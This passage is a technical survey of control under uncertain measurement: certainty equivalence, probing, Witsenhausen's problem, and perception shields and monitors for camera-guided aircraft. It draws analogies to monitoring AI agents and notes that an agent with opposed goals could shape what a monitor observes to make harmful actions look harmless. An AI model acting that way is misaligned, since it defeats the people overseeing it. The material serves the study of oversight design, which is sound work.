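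Lehtomaki and colleagues limit recovery to *minimum-phase* plants. This excludes plants that first respond in the wrong direction, as some aircraft do when they dip briefly before climbing. Recovery restores the margin at the plant's input or output, but not necessarily at both. They also warn against very large feedback gains, because the plant's real phase may be completely unknown at high frequencies. No phase margin is then sufficient, and the loop gain has to stay below 1. *A generalization of the Linear Quadratic Gaussian Loop Transfer Recovery procedure (LQG/LTR)* calls the method a heuristic remedy, and Ursu and Toader show that a controller designed with it can lose its robustness again.

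Designers can instead make the margin part of the design problem. Molander and Willems did this in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws with a Specified Gain and Phase Margin*, but for controllers that measure the full state, so their method leaves out the estimator. H-infinity control, which engineers developed during the 1980s, includes it. This method designs for the worst case instead of the average, limiting how much the system can amplify any disturbance, even one chosen by an opponent. If the designer applies the limit to the right signals, the controller and estimator together provably keep the loop stable for every model error up to a stated size.

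The solution still consists of two Riccati equations, one for control and one for estimation, but the two halves are no longer independent. Either equation may lack a suitable solution if the designer sets too strict a limit. Even when both have one, the two solutions must satisfy a further condition that links them, so a good regulator and a good estimator may fail to meet the limit when combined. The estimator now estimates the control that a regulator with perfect measurement would apply, assuming the worst possible disturbance, so what counts as a good estimate depends on how the controller will use it.

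## Control problems where actions change what is observed

In 1960, A. A. Feldbaum argued that a controller often has to both steer a system using the information it has and investigate the system so that it can steer better later. The LQG controller never needs to investigate, because its actions do not affect the size of its estimation error. Where actions do affect what the controller can learn, certainty equivalence, which treats the current estimate as if it were the true state, may perform as well as the optimal controller, or it may lose almost all the benefit the sensor could have provided.

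### Steering and investigating

The boat starts in still water, 5 units from its mark, and its engine may be wired backwards. A push u moves the boat by b·u, where b is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the average of b is 0. A controller that uses this average as the true value of b calculates that the engine has no effect, and if there is any penalty for using fuel, it leaves the engine off. The boat then stays where it is, so the controller gets no information about b and makes the same decision at every later step.

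A push of 0.1, the simplest form of probing, would answer the question. It raises the expected squared distance at the next step from 25 to 25.01, but the push after that can take the boat to its mark.

Feldbaum showed that dynamic programming, the backward calculation that produced the LQG gain, can in principle find the best balance between the two jobs. This is difficult because the calculation must find the best action for every possible *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible true states given everything observed so far. In the LQG problem, the estimate x̂ is enough to specify the belief because the error variance is known in advance. In general, beliefs can't be simplified this way. If a system can be in any of ten hidden conditions and the designer rounds each probability to the nearest 1%, there are about 4.3 trillion beliefs, and the calculation must consider every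 action and every possible measurement for each of them.

The general model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a controller acts on a changing state that it sees only through measurements. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) notes that finding the optimal policy for a POMDP is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the problem's size. Finding an approximately optimal policy is also PSPACE-hard. Engineers therefore use simpler policies, the most obvious being certainty equivalence.

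### A bound on the loss

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that certainty equivalence loses little if the estimates are good and the problem is smooth. The result holds for any estimator, even one that just returns the latest raw reading.

Smoothness means that similar states lead to similar results. Let d be the distance between two states, and suppose that for every action

- the immediate costs in the two states differ by at most C·d,
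- the probability distributions of the next state differ by at most S·d, measured by how far, on average, probability has to move to turn one into the other.

Let Gₜ be the corresponding constant for the best achievable future cost from step t onwards when the state is visible. It is at most C + S·Gₜ₊₁. Finally, let ηₜ be the expected distance between the true state and the estimate, taken at the worst possible history of observations and actions. If the costs are bounded and the process ends at step T, the expected extra cost of certainty equivalence from step t onwards, compared with the best policy that has the same measurements, is at most

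2 · [ C·ηₜ + Σ ( (S·η_τ + η_τ₊₁)·G_τ₊₁ + C·η_τ₊₁ ) ],

where τ runs from t to T − 1. Every term contains an estimation error, so the loss vanishes as the estimates become exact.

If C = 1 and S = 0.5, G never exceeds 2, and each further step adds at most 8η to the bound. For a sensor that is always within 0.1 of the truth, η is 0.1 and each step adds at most 0.8. If one reading in a hundred may be off by as much as 10, η rises to 0.199 and the bound nearly doubles. If S = 1, the constants G grow with the number of steps left, and the bound grows with the square of that number. If S is above 1, as in a system that is unstable without control, the bound grows exponentially.

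### An allow-or-block decision

In the worked example with 10,000 actions a day, the state is either harmless or harmful, and the distance between the two is 1. The loss is 1 for blocking a harmless action, 1,000 for allowing a harmful one, and 0 for a correct decision. C is then 1,000, and the theorem's bound for a single decision is 2,000·η.

The monitor's verdict can serve as the estimate. A flagged action is harmless 99% of the time, so at the worst history the estimate is wrong just as often. That makes η 0.99 and the bound 1,981, nearly twice the largest loss a single decision can cause. Yet the policy is as good as any that relies on this monitor alone. Blocking a flagged action causes an average loss of 0.99, while allowing it would cause 9.4. Allowing a passed action causes an average loss of 0.005, while blocking it would cause 1.

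The other natural estimate is the more probable state, which is always "harmless" because even a flagged action is harmful less than 1% of the time. With this estimate, η is only 0.0094 and the bound falls to 19. But the policy allows every action, including flagged ones, and so loses 8.4 on each flagged action.

| Estimate | Policy | Bound on the loss | Actual loss per flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor's verdict | Block flagged actions | 1,981 | 0 |
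| The more probable state | Allow everything | 19 | 8.4 |

The worse policy has the much smaller bound. Estimation error counts a false alarm and a miss equally, but their losses differ by a factor of 1,000, so an estimator that makes few errors can still make the high-loss ones.

Irreversible harm raises the constants further. If allowing a harmful action caused damage of 1,000 on every remaining day of the year, one such mistake on the first day would cause total damage of 365,000, and G would have to be at least that large. The theorem does not cover unlimited damage.

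With a continuous state, there may be no constant C. For example, if a pressure vessel bursts at a fixed limit, two pressures on either side of that limit can be arbitrarily close and still differ by the full loss from the explosion. Bozkurt and colleagues allow a more general function of the distance in place of C·d, which covers jumps. But the function must then equal the full height of the jump for any error above zero, so the bound does not shrink as the estimator improves.

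An operator would also struggle to find η, because it is a maximum over all histories and a test set gives only an average miss rate. Even a small bound would mean only that the policy is nearly as good as the best policy using the same monitor, and that best policy may still allow more harm than the limit the operator promised.

### Actions that only gather information

In some problems the controller can take a sensing action that reveals the true state before it acts, but sensing carries a penalty. Bozkurt and colleagues remark that a certainty-equivalent policy will never use this option. The designer of such a policy first solves the problem as if the state were visible, then applies the solution to an estimate of the state. When the state is visible, sensing incurs the penalty and reveals nothing new, so the solution never includes it. The bound still holds, but η covers every history,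 including those in which the controller did not sense the state, so the option to sense does not reduce η.

An audit is a sensing action, as is the reviewer's check in the worked protocol, which exists only because the designer added it by hand. Suppose a perfect audit adds a loss of 0.5. Without an audit, the best response to a flagged action is to block it, with an expected loss of 0.99. Auditing would therefore save about 0.49 per flag, or about 50 a day. The certainty-equivalent policy would never use the audit if it added any loss at all, because the policy treats the monitor's estimate as certain.

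Auditing a single passed action is harder to justify, since it prevents an expected loss of only 0.005. Such audits are mainly useful for learning about the monitor. With one harmful action a day and a miss rate of 5%, the expected loss from misses is 50 a day. If the true rate has risen to 30%, the expected loss is 300 a day, and a lower threshold may be worth the extra false alarms. The operator can detect this change only by auditing passed actions, and the number of audits needed depends on how rare misses are. An operator who treats the measured 5% as exact has no reason to check it, for the same reason that the boat's controller never tried the engine.

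### A sensor that depends on the action

An audit does nothing except gather information. Often a single action both steers the system and determines how much the controller can observe. Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*, worked out how much certainty equivalence can lose in such a system. One of their examples is

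xₜ₊₁ = 0.8·xₜ + uₜ + wₜ,  yₜ = uₜ·xₜ + zₜ,

with a cost of x² + u² per step. The disturbance w has variance 1 and the sensor noise z has variance σ². The only departure from the LQG problem is that the control multiplies the state in the measurement. Electrical resistance works in a similar way: the voltage across a resistor reveals its resistance only while a current flows. With u = 0 the controller receives pure noise.

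The baseline is the best *open-loop* policy, which fixes all its actions before any measurements arrive. In the example, its loss per step eventually reaches 2.78, compared with 1.37 for a controller that sees the state exactly. In an ordinary LQG problem, using the sensor reduces total loss by an amount proportional to time, and certainty equivalence achieves the full reduction.

Here the certainty-equivalent action is u = −0.462·x̂. If σ is 1.45 and the current estimate is 0.1, the action is −0.046. The measurement is then almost all noise and lowers the variance of the next prediction only from 2.778 to 2.773. With so little information, the estimate drifts towards zero, which makes the next action smaller and the next measurement worse. If the estimate starts at exactly zero, the controller never acts and gets no information about the state. The filter computes the right estimate and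 variance at every step, but the certainty-equivalent rule uses only the estimate.

Whether the trap closes depends on a single number, which Maynard-Zhang and colleagues call the information strength:

q = A²K²V²/σ².

In the example, A = 0.8 is the share of the state that carries over to the next step, K = −0.462 is the gain, and V = 2.78 is the variance of the state when the controller ignores the sensor. This gives q = 1.056/σ². Let D = A + K be the share of the state that remains after the controller acts. The expected square of the estimate then changes at each step by a factor of at most D² + q. At σ = 1.45, q is 0.5 and the factor is 0.61, so the estimate shrinks toward zero. As a result, certainty equivalence can save at most about 1.8 over the open-loop policy, however long the system runs.

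To see what probing can do, Maynard-Zhang and colleagues write the total saving over the open-loop policy as a sum over the steps. With long-run values for the coefficients, each step contributes

1.41 × (reduction in the next prediction's variance) − 2.37 × (u + 0.462·x̂)².

The first term is the value of the information. The second is the loss from departing from the certainty-equivalent action, which is zero under certainty equivalence. Adding 0.25 to the action when the estimate is zero causes a loss of 0.148. The resulting measurement lowers the variance by 0.135, a gain of 0.190, which already exceeds the loss. The measurement also moves the estimate away from zero, which makes the next few actions larger and their measurements better. Including these later gains, a small probe at q = 0.5 gains at least 3.6 times what it loses within five steps.

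With a weaker sensor, a designer has to consider later measurements when deciding whether to probe. At q = 0.3, the measurement from a small probe offsets only 83% of the loss the probe causes, so a controller that counted only one step would reject it. When later measurements are included, the total benefit approaches 1.56 times the loss. The break-even point is q₂ = (1 − A²)(1 − D²) / (2(1 − AD)), which is 0.218 in the example.

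The proven results divide the range of q as follows:

| Information strength q | Sensor noise σ | Saving of the best policy | Saving of certainty equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.077 | Above 3.70 | Bounded | Bounded |
| 0.218 to 0.886 | 1.09 to 2.20 | Grows with time | Bounded |
| Above 3.45 | Below 0.55 | Grows with time | Grows with time |

No controller can do much better than ignore a very poor sensor. If the sensor is very good, even small actions bring in enough information to keep the estimate from decaying to zero, provided it did not start there. Between these extremes the sensor is valuable, but certainty equivalence gains almost none of that value. The upper end of this middle range is q = 1 − D² = 0.886, where the factor D² + q reaches 1.

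The theorems do not settle whether any policy achieves a growing saving when q is between 0.077 and 0.218, or what certainty equivalence achieves when q is between 0.886 and 3.45. Simulations with 2,000 runs per policy suggest that the saving from certainty equivalence starts to grow only around q = 3.45. The simulated probing policy added 0.25 to the action when the estimate was near zero, the variance was near its maximum and at least five steps had passed since the last probe. At q = 0.5 its saving grew steadily while that of certainty equivalence stayed flat, but at very low q the probes caused a net loss. A system with three state variables behaved similarly, although the proofs cover only systems with one.

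An operator who reviews more deeply when suspicion is higher may create a similar loop. Low suspicion leads to shallow reviews, which find little, so suspicion stays low whether or not the agent is safe. The thresholds do not transfer, since nobody has a linear model of an agent's behavior. The remedy plausibly does transfer, as a rule that triggers a thorough review when the operator has learned little lately, even if nothing looks wrong.

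### Witsenhausen's counterexample

In all these examples, a single controller makes every decision and remembers everything it has seen. In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen published a problem that splits the decisions between two controllers, and no one has solved it exactly since.

A state X₀ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The first controller sees X₀ exactly and shifts it by U₁, with a penalty of k²·U₁², which makes the new state X₁ = X₀ + U₁. The second controller sees neither X₀ nor U₁, only Y = X₁ + N, where the noise N has variance 1. It then chooses U₂, with no penalty on U₂ itself but a penalty of (X₁ − U₂)² on the remaining error. The two controllers share the objective of minimising the sum of both penalties.

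The dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian, as for the boat. If the second controller could also see X₀, the first would do nothing, the second would subtract X₀, and the total cost would be zero. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous, 2025) explains that dynamic programming does not apply because the second controller lacks the first one's observation.

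Researchers usually compare solutions at k = 0.2 and σ = 5. If both controllers use linear rules, the first multiplies the state by a factor α, and the lowest cost is 0.96. Two values of α achieve it. At α = 0.958, the first controller barely changes the state and leaves the second to handle the noise. At α = 0.042, the first controller removes almost all of the state and incurs the cost of doing so.

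Witsenhausen's rule is cruder but performs much better. The first controller signals to the second through the state, which it moves to +5 if positive and to −5 if negative. For example, it moves a state of 3.2 to 5, at a penalty of 0.04 × 1.8², or 0.13. The second controller may then read 4.1, but because only +5 and −5 are possible, it answers 5, leaving no error. Noise pushes the reading to the wrong side of zero about once in 3.5 million cases.

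Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012), in *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, list the costs that researchers had reached by then and add a lower one of their own:

| First controller's rule | First stage | Second stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear rule | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| Two points at ±5 | 0.404 | 0.00002 | 0.404 |
| Two points at ±3.99 | 0.363 | 0.002 | 0.365 |
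| Staircase found by Kron and colleagues | 0.135 | 0.032 | 0.167 |

The points at ±3.99 give a lower objective value because 3.99 is the average distance of X₀ from zero. The staircase has more levels, so the first controller moves the state less, but the second controller sometimes confuses neighbouring levels. Each step also slopes slightly. Their exact figure is 0.16692, which is no longer the record. *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives* (Tseng, 2019) reports that an algorithm from 2017 outperformed all previous attempts.

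A designer who improves one controller at a time can get stuck at 0.96. When either controller's rule is linear, the other's best response is also linear, so alternating between exact best responses from a linear start never reaches the staircase. Kron and colleagues also alternated, but they restricted the state to a fine grid and lowered k in stages from 3 to 0.2. The steps appeared as k reached 0.4 to 0.6. Telsang and colleagues derived a pair of equations that any optimal pair of rules must satisfy, and they claim that the solution is unique. This claim is false at the benchmark values, because both linear pairs also satisfy the equations.

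*The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) proves that linear rules are always best if σ is at most 1/2. For larger σ, they are best exactly when k reaches a threshold. That threshold is about 1.98 at σ = 5, so the benchmark with k = 0.2 lies far inside the region where nonlinear rules are best. The paper also proves that no optimal rule in that region can be written as a finite expression made of polynomials, exponentials and logarithms, because the ratio of X₁ to X₀ does not approach a limit for extreme states. Simple rules may still come very close to the lowest cost.

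How closely the optimum can be approximated depends on the noise. *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (2010) derives lower bounds on the cost, and according to Lu and Li this work determines the optimum to within a constant factor for all k and σ. *On the Inapproximability of the Discrete Witsenhausen Problem* (2019) considers versions with arbitrary noise and n equally likely starting integers, and proves that even finding a strategy within a factor of n²⁻ᵋ of the optimum is NP-hard for any ε > 0.

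### An overseer and an overseen system

An AI agent resembles the first controller in that its choices affect how easily a monitor can read them. For example, a developer could require the agent to make every database change through one of a few standard commands. The monitor would have fewer cases to tell apart, but the agent would lose some flexibility, much as the first controller uses effort to move the state. The miss rate then depends on both the agent and the monitor, so testing the monitor on another agent's actions may give the wrong figure.

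The benefit also depends on both controllers using the same convention. Suppose the first controller switches from ±5 to ±3.99, which lowers the first-stage cost, but the second keeps answering ±5. The second-stage cost rises from almost nothing to about 1.02, and the total rises to 1.39, which is worse than if the first controller had done nothing. An update to an agent could similarly degrade a monitor that developers tuned to the old version, even if the new agent is no more dangerous.

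Witsenhausen's two controllers have a common goal, which does not carry over to an agent and its overseer. The first controller accepts a cost of its own because it also counts the second one's error. If it counted only its own cost, it would leave the state alone and the total cost would return to 0.96. Similarly, an agent whose developers reward it only for finishing tasks has no reason to make its actions legible unless they also reward or enforce legibility. An agent with goals opposed to the overseer's could use the same influence over what the monitor observes to make harmful actions look harmless.

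## Aircraft taxiing with a neural camera

In the control problems so far, the designer knew how the sensor erred. Nobody can write an equation for the errors of a neural network that estimates position from a photograph, so engineers have to measure them on test images. In use, the images the network receives depend on how the system steers. A much-studied example is an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centreline of a taxiway. A network estimates the aircraft's position, a controller chooses whether to go straight, left or right, and a *shield*, a runtime filter, blocks any proposed action that it cannot show to be safe enough. The network corresponds to the monitor in an oversight protocol, and the shield corresponds to the rule that acts on the monitor's output.

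### The camera as a table of error rates

Boeing developed TaxiNet, an experimental network that estimates from a colour image how many metres the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it points away from the line. The aircraft fails if it strays more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) set out to calculate the probability of failure for the whole loop of camera, network, controller and aircraft. A direct calculation would need a model of every image the camera might take, in any light and weather.

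They replaced the camera and the network with a table. They divided the position into five ranges and the heading into three, ran the network on 11,108 test images, and counted how often it reported each range for each true one. Such a table of counts is a *confusion matrix*. For the heading it gives these rates:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
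| Straight (7,035 images) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left (2,101 images) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

Replacing the camera with this table turns the loop into a Markov chain, a system that moves between a finite number of states with known probabilities. A program called a model checker can then calculate the chance of failure, which took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps.

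An unshielded aircraft that starts on the centreline has a failure chance of about 7% within 5 steps, 34% within 20 and 48% within 30, calculated by multiplying out the published probabilities. More than nine in ten of these failures happen on the right-hand side. The network recognises a right-pointing aircraft only about half the time, and when it gets this wrong, the controller may steer the aircraft further right. This weakness is not visible in the network's average heading accuracy, which is 70%.

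Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a runtime guard, which applies rules to the network's internal activations to detect likely misreadings. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it gives up after ten failures in a row. About 82% of the test images passed, and the network read the heading correctly on 76% of those. If each image passes or fails independently, the probability of ten failures in a row is about 1 in 30 million. In fog, though, the second image will probably fail for the same reason as the first. The table relies on a similar assumption about misreadings, since the model draws a new error at every step. The model therefore doesn't cover cases such as sun glare that misleads the camera for ten steps in a row.

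Because the table's entries are estimates, Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to compute confidence intervals for the failure probability, but the calculation got no further than a horizon of four within two hours. They also assumed that the distribution of images stays fixed over time and that the test set represents it.

### A shield for a perfect camera

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, first proved what a shield can promise when the camera never errs. For each action, their shield calculates the risk of failure over a fixed number of future steps, on the assumption that the controller behaves as safely as possible afterwards. It allows the action if this risk is at most λ. If the aircraft starts in a state with at least one allowed action, and never gets *stuck* in a state where the shield blocks everything, the probability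 of failure within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

With λ = 0.1, the bound is 41% after 5 steps, 65% after 10 and 96% after 30. The shield applies the limit λ to each step rather than to the whole run, so the risk builds up as it did for the monitor's misses. Keeping the total below 1% over 30 steps would require λ to be about 1 in 3,000.

The bound cannot be improved in general. Suppose the aircraft always has one safe action and one with a 10% chance of failure. The shield allows the risky action every time, because the aircraft could still choose the safe one at every later step. A controller that always chooses the risky action therefore reaches the bound exactly, even if the shield looks further ahead.

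*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) likewise notes that standard probabilistic shields do not keep the chance of reaching a bad state below λ. It also proves that no shield can guarantee that limit and be maximally permissive. A small example suggests why. A coin toss decides which of two optional actions an agent will be offered, and each carries a 20% risk. An agent that would accept only one of them fails 10% of the time, which is within a 10% limit, but an agent that would accept both fails 20% of the time. The shield has no information about what the agent would have done after the other toss, so it has to block at least one of the actions for every agent.

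The assumption about stuck states is also strong. An action might lead with 99% probability to a state where every option carries a 10.1% risk, and otherwise to safety. The action's risk is just under 10%, so a shield with λ = 0.1 allows it, and then almost certainly blocks every option at the next step. Scarbro and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that the chance of getting stuck cannot be bounded in general. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop and call for help, so getting stuck is far better than leaving the taxiway, but it ends the run.

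### Conformal prediction

With a real camera the shield doesn't know the true state. *Conformal prediction* replaces the network's single estimate with a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, say 99%. A common version works like this:

1. Set aside calibration images with known states that the network did not see in training.
2. Give each image a score for how badly the network did, such as 1 minus the probability it assigned to the true state.
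3. Sort the scores. With 825 calibration images, the 818th smallest becomes the threshold.
4. For a new image, put every state whose score is at or below the threshold into the set.

Like the spending gate in *Green SARC*, the method requires old and new cases to be exchangeable. If they are, the new image's score is equally likely to take any of the 826 ranks, so it lies at or below the 818th with probability at least 818/826, just over 99%. This holds for any network, whatever the distribution of its errors.

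Scarbro and colleagues used these sets to build a shield that allows an action only if the perfect-camera shield would allow it in every state of the set. They tested it in a simulator, with a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. Of their 5,500 images, they used 825 (15%) for calibration. Larger sets made failure less likely but made it more likely that no action was acceptable in every state. The robot completed more runs with 95% sets than with a shield that used only the network's single estimate, but it completed fewer with 99% and 99.5% sets because it often got stuck.

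The intended guarantee for each step was that, with probability at least 1 − α (the coverage of the sets), the risk of an allowed action in the true state is at most λ. This would follow directly if the calibration images came from the shielded aircraft. In the formal setup, however, the images come from an unshielded aircraft that acts at random, and in the simulation the aircraft was placed at random positions. The guarantee therefore doesn't follow directly, because the shield changes which positions the aircraft visits.

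The coverage of a conformal set is an average over images, so it can change when the shield alters how often the aircraft is in each position. Suppose the sets contain the true state for 97% of images from easy positions and 77% from hard ones. If nine tenths of the calibration images are from easy positions, average coverage is 95%. If the shielded aircraft spends half its time in hard positions, coverage falls to 87%, even though the network and the threshold are the same. A shield that kept the aircraft in easy positions would raise coverage. Similarly, a monitor's miss rate measured on an agent running without the oversight protocol is an average that may change when the protocol is in use.

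Scarbro and colleagues therefore left the guarantee unproved. They proposed collecting new images with the shielded aircraft, recalibrating, and repeating the process. But each recalibration changes the shield, which changes the next set of images, and they leave open whether the procedure leads to a valid guarantee.

### Guarantees for a changing policy

Policy-induced shift has become a formal problem in robotics. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) considers a robot whose surroundings react to it, and notes that every policy update violates exchangeability. Calibration under policy πⱼ gives a safety radius qⱼ, the distance by which the surroundings may depart from the prediction. The paper assumes that a change of policy can raise the score by at most

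M = β_T · ‖πⱼ₊₁ − πⱼ‖,

where the last factor is the largest difference between the two policies and β_T is a constant that describes how sensitive the surroundings are over T steps. The next policy then has to keep a distance of qⱼ + M. If the constant is 2 metres per unit of control and no command changes by more than 0.1, a radius of 1 metre grows to 1.2. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds an offset of the same kind to a conformal threshold that is otherwise valid only for the policy that produced the calibration data.

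Small updates therefore reduce the room to act only slightly, but a large one may eliminate it. An engineer may be able to derive the constant from smooth, known dynamics, but it is much harder to bound how much a camera network's errors can change when an aircraft takes a different path. For a monitor that reads an AI agent's actions, the operator would need a limit on how much the monitor's scores can change when the agent adapts.

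Another repair is to reweight the calibration data. If the new policy visits a situation twice as often as the old one, scores from that situation count double. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) takes this approach, starting from a policy that already meets the safety constraint. The weights are ratios of probabilities under the new and old policies. According to the paper, such quantities are hard to evaluate, particularly in high-dimensional spaces, and this has held back practical use.

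### Error rates for each true state

A change of controller alters how often the aircraft is in each position, but it need not alter how often the network misreads a given position. TaxiNet reads the heading correctly on 70% of the test images. If a new controller had the aircraft pointing right half the time and straight the other half, accuracy would drop to 60% without any change in the rows of the table. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, therefore built their shield on the rows:

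1. For each true state, they count how often the network gives each reading.
2. They turn each count into an interval for the true rate.
3. After every action and reading, the shield updates a set of beliefs about the true state.
4. The shield allows an action only if, under every belief in the set, the perfect-camera shield would allow it with probability at least β.

The intervals in step 2 are Clopper–Pearson intervals. A 95% interval contains every rate that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a count as high as the one observed and at least a 2.5% chance of a count as low. These intervals reach their stated coverage at any sample size, which Scarbro and Mangal need for their proof. Some narrower intervals can fall short. In the heading table, the network classified 211 of 1,972 right-pointing aircraft as pointing left, which gives an interval of roughly 9% to 12%. It classified none of the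 2,101 left-pointing aircraft as pointing right, so the estimated rate is zero, but the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/2101), or about 0.18%.

All the intervals have to hold at once, so Scarbro and Mangal add up the chances that each one fails, which is valid however the failures depend on each other. Their TaxiNet model has 16 states and 16 readings, and therefore 256 intervals, so an overall confidence of 95% requires about 99.98% confidence in each. The upper limit for the zero count would then be 0.44%. The experiments used a 5% level. If that was the level for each interval, the chances of failure add up to more than 100%, and the theorem gives no overall confidence for those runs.

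A two-state example from the paper shows the update. The aircraft stays in state 1 or state 2, and the shield's beliefs put the probability of state 1 anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The network now gives a reading that occurs with probability 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The new probability of state 1 is lowest when the old one was 0.4 and the reading's rates were 0.7 and 0.4:

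(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 7/13 ≈ 0.54.

The most favourable values give 27/31, or 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield allows it for β up to 7/13 and blocks it at β = 0.6. A shield that used only the midpoints (0.5, 0.8 and 0.3) would calculate 0.73 and allow the action at β = 0.6. A second identical reading would raise the lower limit to 0.67, so the robust shield would also allow it.

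With many states, the exact set of beliefs soon becomes too complicated to track, so the shield keeps only an upper and a lower limit for each state's probability. It finds these limits by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. The resulting set is somewhat larger than the exact one, which can make the shield block a safe action but never allow one that the exact set would rule out.

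The final guarantee has two layers. Let γ be the lowest probability that an action the perfect-camera shield allows will keep the aircraft in the safe region. With confidence λ over the random choice of training data (λ is no longer the risk limit here), the aircraft stays safe for H steps with probability at least

(βγ)ᴴ.

The experiments used γ = 1. With β = 0.95 the guarantee is 36% after 20 steps, and with β = 0.90 it is 12%. A 99% guarantee over 20 steps would require β = 0.9995, so the shield would have to be almost certain of the state before every move.

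Unlike the conformal shield's proof, this one covers a changed controller, but it needs several other conditions. The model of the aircraft's movement must be exact. The rates in each row must stay within their intervals, and a row is independent of the controller only if the state includes everything that affects the reading. TaxiNet's five position ranges each span about 3 metres on average, and a controller that keeps to one edge of a range could change the error rate for that range. The intervals allow only for sampling error, so a rate that moves by thirty percentage points in fog would fall outside them. The rates may vary within their intervals from step to step, but persistent glare can make the second identical reading in the example much weaker evidence than the calculation assumes.

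For an AI agent, the corresponding measurement would be the monitor's miss rate for each kind of harmful action. That would protect the operator if the mix of harmful actions changed, but not if the agent found a kind that hadn't been measured.

### Failures and stuck runs

Scarbro and Mangal simulated 200 runs of 20 steps for each shield, drawing the error rates from within the intervals. In the table, the point-estimate shield tracks a single belief and treats the measured rates as exact. The conformal shield appears only in a separate comparison with images from the robot simulator, where the task was harder for the other shields.

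| Shield | Images | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, β = 0.90 | TaxiNet | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Point-estimate, β = 0.95 | TaxiNet | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Point-estimate, β = 0.90 | TaxiNet | 36% | 1% | 63% |
| Latest reading only, β = 0.95 | TaxiNet | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Robust, β = 0.90 | Simulator | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Point-estimate, β = 0.95 | Simulator | 47% | 15% | 38% |
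| Conformal, 99.5% sets | Simulator | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal, 95% sets | Simulator | 75% | 0% | 25% |

The conformal shield with 99.5% sets had the fewest failures in its comparison, but it completed only 2% of its runs. Failures alone are not enough to judge a shield, because one that blocked every action would never fail.

Scarbro and Mangal compare the two shields at the settings where each fails least, which is 25.5% of runs for the robust shield and 35.5% for the point-estimate shield. Loosening the point-estimate shield to β = 0.90 barely changes its failure rate and almost eliminates stuck runs. Compared with that looser setting, the robust shield avoids 10.5 failures per 100 runs but adds 20.5 stuck runs, or about two for each failure avoided. That trade is good for an aircraft that can safely wait on a taxiway, but poor where stopping is dangerous.

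The size of the advantage is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for the two lowest failure rates, 20–32% and 29–43%, overlap. Choosing the best of nine thresholds on the same runs that measure it also makes any shield look somewhat better than it is. The robust shield failed more often at the stricter β = 0.95 (34%) than at 0.90, which may be chance. Further runs also varied the width of the intervals and used unfavourable error rates. In these, the lowest failure rates were 27% for the robust shield and 29.5% for the point-estimate shield. At those settings, the robust shield got stuck in 19.5% of runs and the point-estimate shield in 0.5%.

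The guarantee held by a wide margin. At β = 0.90, the guaranteed probability of safety was 12%, and 74.5% of runs avoided failure. Most actions the shield allowed were much safer than the threshold required, but a quarter of the runs still failed. Scarbro and Mangal attribute these failures to the camera, since a shield cannot recover information the camera never supplied.

How much the set of beliefs helps depends on how well a reading identifies the state. In a pole-balancing task with almost unambiguous readings, every shield that could be run failed in at most 3% of runs and never got stuck. In a grid world with 50 states and only three possible readings, the robust shield cut failures from 16% to 5.5% but increased stuck runs from 52.5% to 80.5%. The robust shield could not handle a larger grid world with 344 states. Even for TaxiNet, it took 83 milliseconds per decision on average,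 compared with 9 microseconds for the point-estimate shield.

### Monitors for a landing camera

A shield that uses intervals still needs something to notice when conditions have changed. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested monitors for this purpose on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. They combined three monitors, any of which could reject an image:

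- The operating-range monitor checks that the aircraft's position and angles lie within the planned approach.
- The image monitor checks brightness, saturation and two other properties against the training images.
- The activation monitor compares the network's internal activations with those from correct detections.

Together, the monitors rejected about half of the images that the network got wrong. Dario and colleagues also report an *availability cost* of 0.311, the share of all images that the monitors rejected although the network was right. Their figures convert into the terms of the worked example as follows:

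| Monitor | Wrong results rejected | Correct results rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating range | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal activations | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

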